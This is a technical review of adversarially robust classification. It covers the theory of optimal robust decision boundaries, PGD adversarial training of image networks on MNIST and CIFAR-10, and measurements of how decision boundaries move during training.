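Suppose class 0 makes up 80% of the data and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Class 1 makes up the other 20% and has mean 3 and the same spread. The classifier predicts class 1 above a threshold t, so attacks succeed on class-0 points above t − ε and on class-1 points below t + ε. Moving t slightly to the right rescues class-0 points near t − ε and gives up class-1 points near t + ε. At the best threshold the two effects cancel:

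$$0.8\,\varphi(t-\epsilon) = 0.2\,\varphi(t+\epsilon-3), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = 1.5+\frac{\ln 4}{3-2\epsilon}\quad\text{for } \epsilon<1.5,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. At ε = 0 this is the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its more probable label.

| Radius ε | Best threshold t | Robust share of class 0 | Robust share of class 1 | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
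| 0 | 1.96 | 97.5% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 95.5% | 62.1% | 5.3% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 2.89 | 97.0% | 18.8% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.4 | 8.43 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The attack in effect moves the class means to ε and 3 − ε. As the means get closer, the class shares matter more, and the boundary moves toward the rarer class. On a line, moving the boundary away from one class's points moves it toward the other's. At ε = 0.5, keeping the Bayes threshold would leave 92.8% of class 0 and 70.5% of class 1 robust, a worst-case error of 11.7%. The best threshold lowers this error by half a percentage point but makes class 1 less robust than it would be without adversarial training.

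With equal shares, the threshold stays at 1.5. Frank shows that this threshold remains optimal until ε reaches half the distance between the means, and that beyond that point the optimal classifiers give every input the same label.

No more complicated region does better than a single threshold. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove this in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) for two normal distributions with equal spread, any class shares and L2 attacks, which on a line are the same as L-infinity attacks. Take any classifier and, for each class, replace the set where it errs with a half-line of the same probability under that class. Among all sets of a given normal probability, half-lines grow least when you add every point within ε, so the replacement never helps the attacker. The half-lines together cover the line, so you can shrink them until they meet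 at a single threshold. The resulting classifier errs no more often than the original, with or without an attack.

In several dimensions, L2 attacks shift the flat boundary between such classes without rotating it, but L-infinity attacks can rotate it. For class means at μ and −μ, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best linear classifier against L-infinity attacks uses the coordinates of μ after moving each toward zero by ε, and ignores those smaller than ε in absolute value. The boundary can then differ from the Bayes boundary even when the classes are equally common.

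A third class makes sudden changes in the best classifier possible. In one example, three classes lie on a line, with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The Bayes classifier gives the middle class its own interval, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower worst-case error. As the radius or the class shares vary, the best classifier can switch abruptly between giving the middle class an interval and never predicting it.

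Frank proves a related rule for two classes on a line. Apart from harmless relabelling, the intervals of an optimal region and the gaps between them are all longer than 2ε. Every point in a shorter interval would be within ε of the other label, so none would be protected.

### Sparser data and curved boundaries

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive the matching condition for higher dimensions. Write p₀ and p₁ for the class densities, each multiplied by its class's share of the data. For Euclidean balls and a smooth boundary, every boundary point x of a best region satisfies

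$$p_1(x-\epsilon\nu)\prod_i(1-\epsilon\kappa_i) = p_0(x+\epsilon\nu)\prod_i(1+\epsilon\kappa_i),$$

where ν is the unit normal pointing out of A and the κ<sub>i</sub> are the boundary's curvatures at x, positive where A bulges outward. The products correct for area. A patch of a bulging boundary grows when it moves outward by ε and shrinks when it moves inward, so the strip outside A is larger than the strip inside.

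For small ε, expanding this condition gives the outward displacement s of the boundary from its Bayes position:

$$s \approx -\frac{\epsilon}{c}\left(\kappa\,p+\frac{\partial p}{\partial\nu}\right),$$

where p = p₀ + p₁, κ is the sum of the curvatures, and c is the rate at which p₀ − p₁ grows in the outward direction. The boundary moves toward sparser data and toward the inside of its own bends. It moves less where the more probable label changes sharply, because c is large there.

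A line has no curvature, so only the density matters. In the 80/20 example, the data become sparser to the right of the Bayes threshold, and the formula gives a shift of about 0.31ε in that direction. The boundary can move even when the two classes are equally common. If both are centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the Bayes classifier assigns the narrow class the interval from −1.36 to 1.36. Frank's formula for this case gives an interval from −2.35 to 2.35 at ε = 0.5, so each end moves by almost 2ε.

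To isolate curvature, take a disc of radius 2 in the plane. At distance r from the centre, let p₀ be proportional to r and p₁ to 2 − r, so that the total density is the same everywhere. The Bayes region for class 1 is the disc of radius 1. Among discs, the matching condition selects the radius

$$R = \tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{1-4\epsilon-4\epsilon^2}\Big),$$

which is 0.94 at ε = 0.05 and 0.87 at ε = 0.1. Above about 0.18, labelling everything class 0 has a lower worst-case error than any disc.

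García Trillos and Murray treat ε as time and derive an equation for how the boundary moves as ε grows. In one dimension, under mild assumptions, they prove that following this equation from the Bayes boundary gives the best region for small ε. In higher dimensions the equation resembles mean curvature flow, in which each piece of a surface moves at a speed equal to its curvature, so bumps flatten and closed surfaces shrink.

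*A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (Bungert, Laux and Stinson, 2024) makes the connection rigorous beyond small ε, but for a modified procedure. The procedure starts from the Bayes classifier and repeatedly solves a new problem, in which the previous classifier labels the points and each point's weight grows with its distance from the previous boundary. As ε shrinks, the sequence of boundaries approaches a mean curvature flow with an extra drift toward sparser data, as long as that flow stays smooth.

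The weights make the penalty for moving a smooth boundary a small distance s proportional to s², so small moves that shorten the boundary lower the objective. Without the weights, the penalty would be proportional to s and would exceed the reduction from shortening the boundary, so the boundary would never move. The original problem also has a quadratic penalty at its first step, because p₀ and p₁ are equal on the Bayes boundary. The flow describes ideal regions, so whether the boundaries of trained networks also become flatter has to be measured.

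### Choosing among Bayes classifiers

If the classes are equally probable throughout some area, the Bayes boundary can run anywhere within it. Bungert and Stinson (2022) show in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that as the radius ε goes to zero, the regions that minimize worst-case error converge, at least along a subsequence, to a Bayes classifier with the smallest density-weighted perimeter. For example, if both classes have a density proportional to 1 + x² on a stretch of line around 0, every threshold there gives the same error on clean data, but for small ε the worst-case error is lowest at 0, where the data are sparsest.

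The theorem requires some regularity. A smooth boundary and continuous densities are enough, but jumps in the densities can cause problems, even in an example Bungert and Stinson use to illustrate the theorem. Class 0 has density 3/16 from −2 to −1 and 2/16 from −1 to 1, while class 1 has density 2/16 from −1 to 1 and 5/16 from 1 to 2. Any threshold from −1 to 1 is a Bayes classifier. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at every other threshold in that range, which suggests that adversarial training selects −1.

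But direct calculation gives a worst-case error of 1/4 + 5ε/16 at −1 and only 1/4 + 4ε/16 at every threshold between −1 + ε and 1 − ε. To get the smaller perimeter, the boundary would have to move ε beyond −1, which adds 3ε/16 to the clean error. The theorem's precise condition rules out such cases because it allows only adjustments much smaller than ε.

### How far the boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) bounds the Hausdorff distance between the best robust region and the Bayes region within a bounded part of the space. This is the largest distance from any point of either region to the other region. For every ε up to 1, it is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, meaning that it may have corners but no infinitely sharp cusps. It is at most a constant times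 ε if the boundary is regular, which for Euclidean balls means that its direction changes at a bounded rate.

The theorem assumes that both densities are continuous and vary at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary, and that their sum is positive everywhere. It also assumes that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. These conditions make the Bayes boundary unique. They fail if an empty gap separates the classes, as appears to happen in common image datasets, because a boundary can then move within the gap without increasing the classification error.

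The proof compares the best region, which extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region, with a smaller one made by cutting out a ball of radius r around its farthest point. Class 0 is denser there by an amount proportional to D, so the cut would remove more class-0 failures than it adds class-1 failures if both came from balls of the same size. But the new class-1 failures can come from a ball whose radius is larger by 2ε, which in d dimensions increases the volume by a fraction of about 2dε/r. The best region can therefore be optimal only if D is at most of the order of dε/r. Near a corner, r can be no larger than about D, so D is at most of the order of √(dε). Next to a regular boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so D is at most of the order of dε.

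Morris and colleagues give heuristic examples to show that neither rate can be improved. Rounding off a right-angled corner in the plane at scale r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which lowers the penalty in proportion to εr. It also raises the clean error in proportion to r³, because the affected area grows like r² and the difference in density like r. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. For a disc, the shift is of order ε, as in the example above.

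The theorem also covers L-infinity balls, but different shapes then count as regular under the paper's definition. An axis-aligned square is regular, including at its corners, because the set of points within L-infinity distance ε of a square is a larger square. A circle is not regular, so the theorem guarantees only that its boundary shifts by at most order √ε. The same kind of balancing suggests that the true shift is smaller, of order ε<sup>2/3</sup>, with flat facets forming where the circle's tangent is parallel to an axis.

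Morris and Murray had earlier proved a rate of ε<sup>1/(d+2)</sup> under stronger assumptions, in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024). In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, that rate requires an ε of 10<sup>−12</sup> to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. The new exponents do not depend on dimension, but the constants do. In the regular case the constant is proportional to d, and for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 the product dε is about 96, while colour values run from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factors are very small, the bound is too loose to restrict the boundary for CIFAR-10 at this ε.

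Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, which assumes that both classes have positive density throughout a bounded domain. It requires enough data to resolve the boundary everywhere, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, from roughly ε<sup>−1.5d</sup> for boundaries with corners to at most ε<sup>−3d</sup>. (ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first proof of a lemma that extends this version to L-infinity balls.) For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the lower figure is about 10<sup>6,900</sup> images, while the training set has 50,000. With so few points, the balls around them may not overlap at all, and then every boundary that separates the two classes' balls without crossing any is equally good under the objective.

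### Robustness against accuracy

Morris and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpart to two earlier results on the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can have both low clean error and low worst-case error. Nakkiran proved, for linear classifiers on another problem, that the worst-case error plus some positive power of the clean error is at least 1. If that power were one half, for example, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a worst-case error of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the classifiers, not to robustness itself.

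This explanation doesn't cover the first construction. The result of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier in the model as Dobriban and colleagues set it out, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. In the model, one coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, with a fixed probability, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of many other coordinates is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of, say, 0.1 times the label. Averaging a thousand of these other coordinates predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy.

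An L-infinity attack of radius 0.2 can give the weak coordinates exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked input whose strong coordinate is right then looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak coordinates on some of these clean inputs, but it then misclassifies the matching attacked inputs, which are 19 times as common. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, however complex it is.

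The distance theorem is compatible with both results. Nakkiran's inequality covers only classifiers with flat boundaries, while the theorem allows any region. Tsipras and colleagues' construction uses a radius as large as the distance between the class means in every weak coordinate, and its strong coordinate takes only two values, so the data have no density and the theorem does not apply. The conflict also fades at smaller radii. Under an attack of radius 0.01, the average of the thousand weak coordinates still predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy.

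Accuracy in the theorem also refers to the position of the boundary, not the share of correct predictions. Near the Bayes boundary the two labels are almost equally probable, so moving the boundary by a small distance s adds clean error only of order s². A shift of order ε therefore adds about ε² to the clean error, and a shift of √ε adds at most about ε.

Minimising the worst-case error can raise the clean error, even with unlimited capacity. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two normal classes of unequal size, no classifier minimises both. In the 80/20 example, the best robust threshold adds 0.3 percentage points to the clean error at a radius of 0.5 and 15 points at a radius of 1.4.

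## The first PGD-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

There is no formula for an image network's inner maximum, and the network learns from a fixed set of images instead of the whole distribution. When Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD training in 2017, they argued that it still solves the min-max problem well enough to make networks robust. In their preprint's abstract, they promised a guarantee against "any adversary", but they changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the 2018 conference version.

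The MNIST network trained on handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. The perturbation radius was 0.3, and each search took 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and each search took seven steps of 2 levels. The CIFAR-10 networks were a residual network, in which blocks of layers add corrections to their own input, and a version of it with ten times as many filters per layer.

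Seven steps of 2 can move a colour value by at most 14 brightness levels, but the ball is 16 levels wide, so from a random start about one value in eight is too far from a given face of the ball to reach it. Mądry and colleagues used a new random start for each image on every pass through the data, and saw no benefit from trying several starts per pass.

A drawing in the paper shows why a robust boundary may have to be more complicated than an accurate one. A straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares around them, and only a winding boundary avoids all the squares. The same happens in a smaller example with class A points at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a class B point at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes with a margin of 0.5, the most any line can achieve. Squares of radius 0.8 around the three points do not touch, but B's square reaches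 down between the two A squares, so every straight line cuts at least one of them. A U-shaped boundary around B's square avoids all three.

### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliable the inner search is by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test images per dataset, until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster without outliers. This held for networks trained on clean images and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

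The maxima were far apart, about as far as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the image were nearly at right angles. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step would not reach them.

If nearly all runs end at about the same loss, a single run is a fair estimate of what PGD can find, which supports using one start per pass. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients with respect to the input will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every such "first-order adversary". They compared limiting the guarantee in this way to cryptography, which considers only attackers with bounded computing power.

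The experiment can't rule out rare higher maxima, as the paper acknowledges. PGD finds a maximum only if it starts in that maximum's basin, the set of points from which it climbs there. If the basin were a box spanning 99% of the ball's width in each of the 3,072 dimensions, it would fill only about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of the ball, and 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all miss it. The runs also use the same search rule, so any weakness in the rule affects all of them.

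### Danskin's theorem and a mistaken corollary

The worst perturbation changes as the parameters change, but the gradient used in the outer step ignores that. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s states when ignoring it is harmless. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss at one image, the maximum of ℓ(θ, δ) over the allowed perturbations δ. When the parameters move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

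$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta),$$

where Δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues admit that their networks violate two of the theorem's assumptions. The loss is not differentiable everywhere, because ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) put kinks in it. They argue that the kinks take up zero volume in parameter space, so training should never land on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, while the theorem assumes a global maximum. They therefore propose applying the theorem to a smaller part of the ball, in which the loss is highest at the point PGD found. The step then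 lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the theorem implies nothing about the rest of the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search.

A poor search can also stall training. Liang and colleagues note that the gradient may be zero at a point wrongly taken for the maximum. If PGD stops at an input that the network classifies correctly and very confidently, while a misclassified input lies elsewhere in the ball, the image contributes almost nothing to the update and does little to move the boundary outward.

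The third problem went unnoticed for several years. Mądry and colleagues state, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is not zero. They prove that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and conclude that moving the opposite way lowers it. This inference is valid for a differentiable function, but when there are several maximisers, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample and showed that the step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate (the factor that sets the step size).

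Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, uses the function |x| as an example in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). This function is the maximum of xδ for δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step makes x negative and raises |x|. No step could lower |x| here, since 0 is already the minimum.

When two inputs in the same ball tie for the highest loss, a gradient step on one of them can raise the maximum loss even though a different step would lower it. Suppose a model has two parameters, t₁ and t₂, and the two inputs have losses t₁ + 2t₂ and t₁ − 2t₂, plus a shared constant. The losses are equal at the origin, where the gradient of the first is (1, 2). A step of size s against that gradient leads to (−s, −2s), which lowers the first loss by 5s but raises the second, and therefore the maximum, by 3s. This happens however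 small s is. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

A near tie has the same effect as an exact tie when the step is long enough. If the first loss is larger by g, the step raises the maximum whenever s exceeds g/3. Near ties are probably common when many separate maxima have similar losses, as in the experiment with 100,000 starts.

On the next step, the search finds the second input, whose gradient is (1, −2). A step of the same size against that gradient leads to (−2s, 0), where both losses are 2s lower than at the start. The maximum has risen by 3s and then fallen by 5s. The linear classifier trained at ε = 0.9 zigzags between two corners of the ball in the same way and still converges. The corollary is false, but training can make progress over many steps without lowering the worst-case loss at each one.

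Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It collects several maximisers, finds the shortest weighted average of their gradients and steps in the opposite direction. In the example, equal weights give (1, 0), so the step goes along (−1, 0). For the same step length, DDi lowers the maximum by about 2.2s per step, compared with an average of s for the zigzag.

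On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi made robustness rise faster early in training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values inside a network). PGD training did better in standard networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they know of no theory that explains why. Cevher concludes that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

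Accuracy under attack can overstate such improvements, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows for DDi on text classifiers. A film-review classifier trained with DDi had 61% accuracy under one word-substitution attack, compared with about 20% for ordinary training, but its accuracy fell to 23% when the attacker rescaled the logits before searching. DDi scales every gradient to a fixed length, which in these experiments made the model so overconfident that the attacks could not search effectively. Almost all of the apparent gain came from the size of the logits, which does not affect the position of the boundary.

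Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that training may never converge if it alternates between fully optimizing the attack and fully optimizing the classifier, even when the classifier is linear. The game they study nevertheless has a unique equilibrium, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

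### Small networks that predict a single class

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity on MNIST with a series of networks, each twice the size of the one before. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its third. Larger networks had lower loss on the PGD examples used in training.

Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned to classify the digits when trained on clean images. A network that predicts one class everywhere has no decision boundary, so it classifies every image of that class correctly and robustly, and misclassifies all the others. Mądry and colleagues attribute this collapse to limited capacity, arguing that a small network can gain robustness only by losing accuracy on clean images.

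On CIFAR-10, making the residual network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under a 20-step attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Width alone gives little protection, since the wide network trained on clean images reached 95.2% accuracy on clean test images but only 3.5% under the same attack.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues offer a different explanation of the collapse in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020). They point out that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one, so good solutions often exist but training fails to find them. In one example, the model has a single parameter θ and a single input x = 1, and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)) falls as θ becomes more negative. An attack of size ε changes the loss to ln(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). The slope of this new loss is (1 − ε)/2 just to the left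 of θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right, so the gradient jumps by ε.

At ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, and training still moves θ in the negative direction, though slowly once θ is below zero. At ε = 1.2 the left slope is −0.1, so the loss rises in both directions from θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues observed a related effect in deep networks. ReLU units that are always off give the same output under every perturbation, so adversarial training favours them. If a whole layer switches off for every training image, the layers before it receive no gradient and the network predicts a constant from then on. This happens mostly in narrow networks at large radii.

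Their remedy is to start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, this lowered the error under the training attack from 8.6% to about 6.7% and also lowered the clean error. Collapse under a fixed radius is therefore weak evidence that a network is too small. Some networks must still be too small, since a linear classifier cannot separate the three squares in the example above at any stage of training.

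The radius also affects the end of training. When Liu and colleagues trained a residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images, its gradients were close to zero in the last 2,000 updates. With adversarial training, the gradients stayed well above zero and were larger at larger radii, so the parameters were still changing. The loss also curved more sharply around the final parameters. When Liu and colleagues shifted the parameters slightly in the most sharply curved direction, PGD found very different perturbations and the robust training error rose. Shifting them in a random direction had little effect on either. So even late in training, a small update can change which perturbations in the ball increase the loss most.

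### Accuracy under stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues evaluated their trained networks on test images, using the trained radius and increasingly thorough searches.

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
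| PGD, 40 steps, best of 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

For comparison, the accuracy of a network trained on clean MNIST images fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack alone. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against that one-step attack had 0% accuracy under PGD. The PGD-trained network's 45.8% was a large improvement, though Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory", and later training methods have raised it considerably.

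The table also shows roughly how much the attack used in training misses. On MNIST, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points from its clean level, and a single run of the training attack lowered it by 5.6. The training attack therefore missed about four in ten of the test images on which the strongest attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the drops were 41.5 and 37.3 points, so the training attack missed about one in ten.

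This can happen even though the losses are tightly grouped. When an image's worst-case loss is close to the level at which the prediction changes, a small spread is enough for one run to end just on the correct side of the boundary and another just across it. The loss experiment also used only five images per dataset, too few to show what happens on a few percent of images.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a loss based on the logit margin, which avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and misclassification that Robey and colleagues describe. Accuracy against this attack was 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30 steps and 94.0% on MNIST after 40, close to the results with cross-entropy.

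Later tests gave less support to the conjecture about first-order attacks. Liu and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.4 and measured an error of 10.9% under PGD with 100 steps. The error was 15.2% under AutoPGD, which uses the same gradients and number of steps but adjusts its own step size, and 19.6% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients and changes random square patches of the image. The conjecture doesn't cover Square Attack, but AutoPGD is a first-order attack, so the gap of more than four points between it and PGD is evidence against the conjecture. The results for their CIFAR-10 residual network fit the conjecture better, with errors of 55.0% under PGD, 57.3% under AutoPGD and 50.6% under Square Attack.

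Mądry and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples made for an independently trained copy. The network classified 64.2% of these correctly, compared with 50.0% when the attacker used its own gradients. Many perturbed images that cross one network's boundary therefore stay on the correct side of the other's, so two runs of the same method on the same data put the boundary in different places inside the balls.

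These figures are all for test images, so they do not directly check the promise about the training points. During training, the loss fell steadily at the points PGD found around the training images.

### Beyond the trained radius and in other norms

The networks were at least as accurate at smaller perturbation radii as at the radius used in training. This must be true if the attack is reliable, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above its training radius of 0.3. The training objective allows this drop because it covers only perturbations within that radius.

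However it was trained, a network that is robust on about 90% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3 must lose most of that robustness by the time the radius passes 0.5. As Mądry and colleagues note in discussing an earlier paper, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so it can then be robust only on images of one digit, about a tenth of the data.

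The network's first layer may explain why the drop is so sudden. Adversarial training left only three of its 32 filters in use, each with a single nonzero weight. Each of these filters outputs zero when a pixel's brightness is below a threshold and passes the brightness on when it is above. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so a threshold between those values still separates them. Once the radius exceeds the threshold, an attacker can raise every black pixel above it at once. This explanation fits the measured drop, though the paper doesn't offer it.

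Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, it misclassified every test image under PGD attack.

They also attacked the networks with L2 perturbations. The MNIST network kept accuracy they describe as quite good up to a length of 4.5, even though the L-infinity cube of radius 0.3 used in training contains every L2 perturbation only up to length 0.3. A perturbation of length 4.5 can turn 20 pixels from black to white, changing each by more than three times what the cube allows. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each by only 0.16, which is well inside the cube.

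The L2 result comes from PGD alone, and the thresholds make PGD less reliable here. A filter below its threshold has zero output and zero gradient, so PGD gets no signal from a black pixel until it happens to push that pixel over the threshold. An attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount could succeed where PGD has no gradient to follow. The measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on L2 robustness and may be a loose one.

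## Measurements of the boundary around real images, during and after training

Accuracy under attack measures how often an attack of a given size succeeds. The distance from each image to the decision boundary gives more detail, and repeating the measurement during training shows which way the boundary moves. Exact distances take a lot of computation for deep networks, so most researchers estimate them with attacks that look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. A successful attack finds an input that the network labels differently, so the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the distance.

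### Distances over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues tracked these estimates in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) using an attack called DeepFool. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current input, moves the input to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the distances over 1,000 random images. Their main example is a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images.

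Under clean training, the average distance from images to the decision boundary was very small at the random starting parameters and jumped during the first epoch. It then shrank for the rest of the 40 epochs, quickly at first and more slowly later, in both L2 and L-infinity. Training and test images had about the same distances. In linear classifiers, by contrast, clean training slowly brings the L2 margin to its largest possible value.

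Mickisch and colleagues could not explain the decline in distance. Overfitting was probably not the cause, because the distances shrank while the test error was still falling. A lack of capacity is also unlikely, because the same architectures kept larger distances when training included adversarial examples, and on MNIST they did so with almost no errors on clean images.

In the adversarial runs, PGD examples replaced half of the images in each training batch. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary still declined, but later and much less than under clean training. On MNIST, the L-infinity distance rose throughout training. Mickisch and colleagues ran adversarial training only on these two simple datasets, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

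The L2 distances were also larger, although PGD searched for L-infinity perturbations. But DeepFool follows gradients, so it can overestimate distances where the gradients are uninformative. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) cites a test by Schott and colleagues in which L2 attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 35%.

Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they kept getting closer under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, which penalises mistakes and so moves the boundary toward misclassified images. A shrinking distance can therefore be a sign of progress for these images. When the boundary passes one of them, the image becomes correctly classified but has a very small margin, which lowers the average margin of correctly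 classified images. Under clean training, newly correct images explain only part of the decline in that average, because the margins of correctly classified images shrank in general.

### Deriving the boundary's speed

The average margin can rise while many individual margins shrink, so Xu and colleagues also follow single images, using their formula for the boundary's speed. It divides the rate at which training raises the logit margin φ at the nearest boundary point $\hat x$ by the L1 norm of φ's gradient there. The derivation treats the parameters θ, the point $\hat x$ and its L-infinity distance R from the image x as functions of time.

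The point $\hat x$ stays on the boundary as the boundary moves, so φ is always zero there. Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\nabla_x\varphi\cdot\frac{d\hat x}{dt}+\nabla_\theta\varphi\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=0.$$

The first term depends on how the cube of radius R around x touches the boundary. The cube just reaches the boundary at $\hat x$, where some coordinates differ from those of x by exactly R and the rest by less. A coordinate that differs by less than R could move either way inside the cube. If φ changed with it, one of those moves would make φ negative, and the boundary would be closer than R. The gradient of φ in that coordinate must therefore be zero. In the coordinates that differ by exactly R, moving further from x lowers φ.

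When R grows, all the coordinates at distance R move outward at the rate dR/dt. This lowers φ at a rate of dR/dt times the sum of the absolute gradients, so the first term equals $-\frac{dR}{dt}\|\nabla_x\varphi\|_1$. The second term is the rate at which training raises φ at $\hat x$. Solving for dR/dt gives the formula. A negative speed means the boundary is moving toward the image.

The derivation assumes that $\hat x$ moves smoothly, which fails when a piece of boundary disappears. Suppose an image lies at 0 on a line and φ equals (x − 1)² − c near x = 1. A small region with the wrong label extends from 1 − √c to 1 + √c. If training lowers c at a rate of 1, the near end of the region moves away from the image at speed 1/(2√c), which grows without limit as the region shrinks to nothing. When the region vanishes, the margin jumps to the distance of the next closest piece of boundary.

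### Updates that bring the boundary closer

Xu and colleagues measured these speeds on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They replaced its batch normalisation with group normalisation, because batch normalisation gives a network different boundaries in training and evaluation. They used two partly trained versions. One, trained only on clean images, had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other, trained adversarially, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

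Each version received a single update of adversarial training, with ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. For every correctly classified image in the batch used to compute that update, Xu and colleagues located the nearest boundary point and computed the boundary's speed there. The boundary moved toward 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

The search for the nearest boundary point used the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly projects onto linear approximations of the boundary while staying close to the original image. FAB may find a point that is only locally nearest. The speed formula still holds for that part of the boundary, but another part could be closer and moving in the opposite direction.

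Because all images share the same parameters, an update can do this while lowering the average loss. Let g<sub>i</sub> be the gradient of image i's loss with respect to the parameters, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients over the batch. A small gradient step of size s changes the loss of image i by about −s g<sub>i</sub>·ḡ. Averaged over the batch, the change is −s‖ḡ‖², which is never positive. But g<sub>i</sub>·ḡ can be negative for a single image, and then that image's loss rises.

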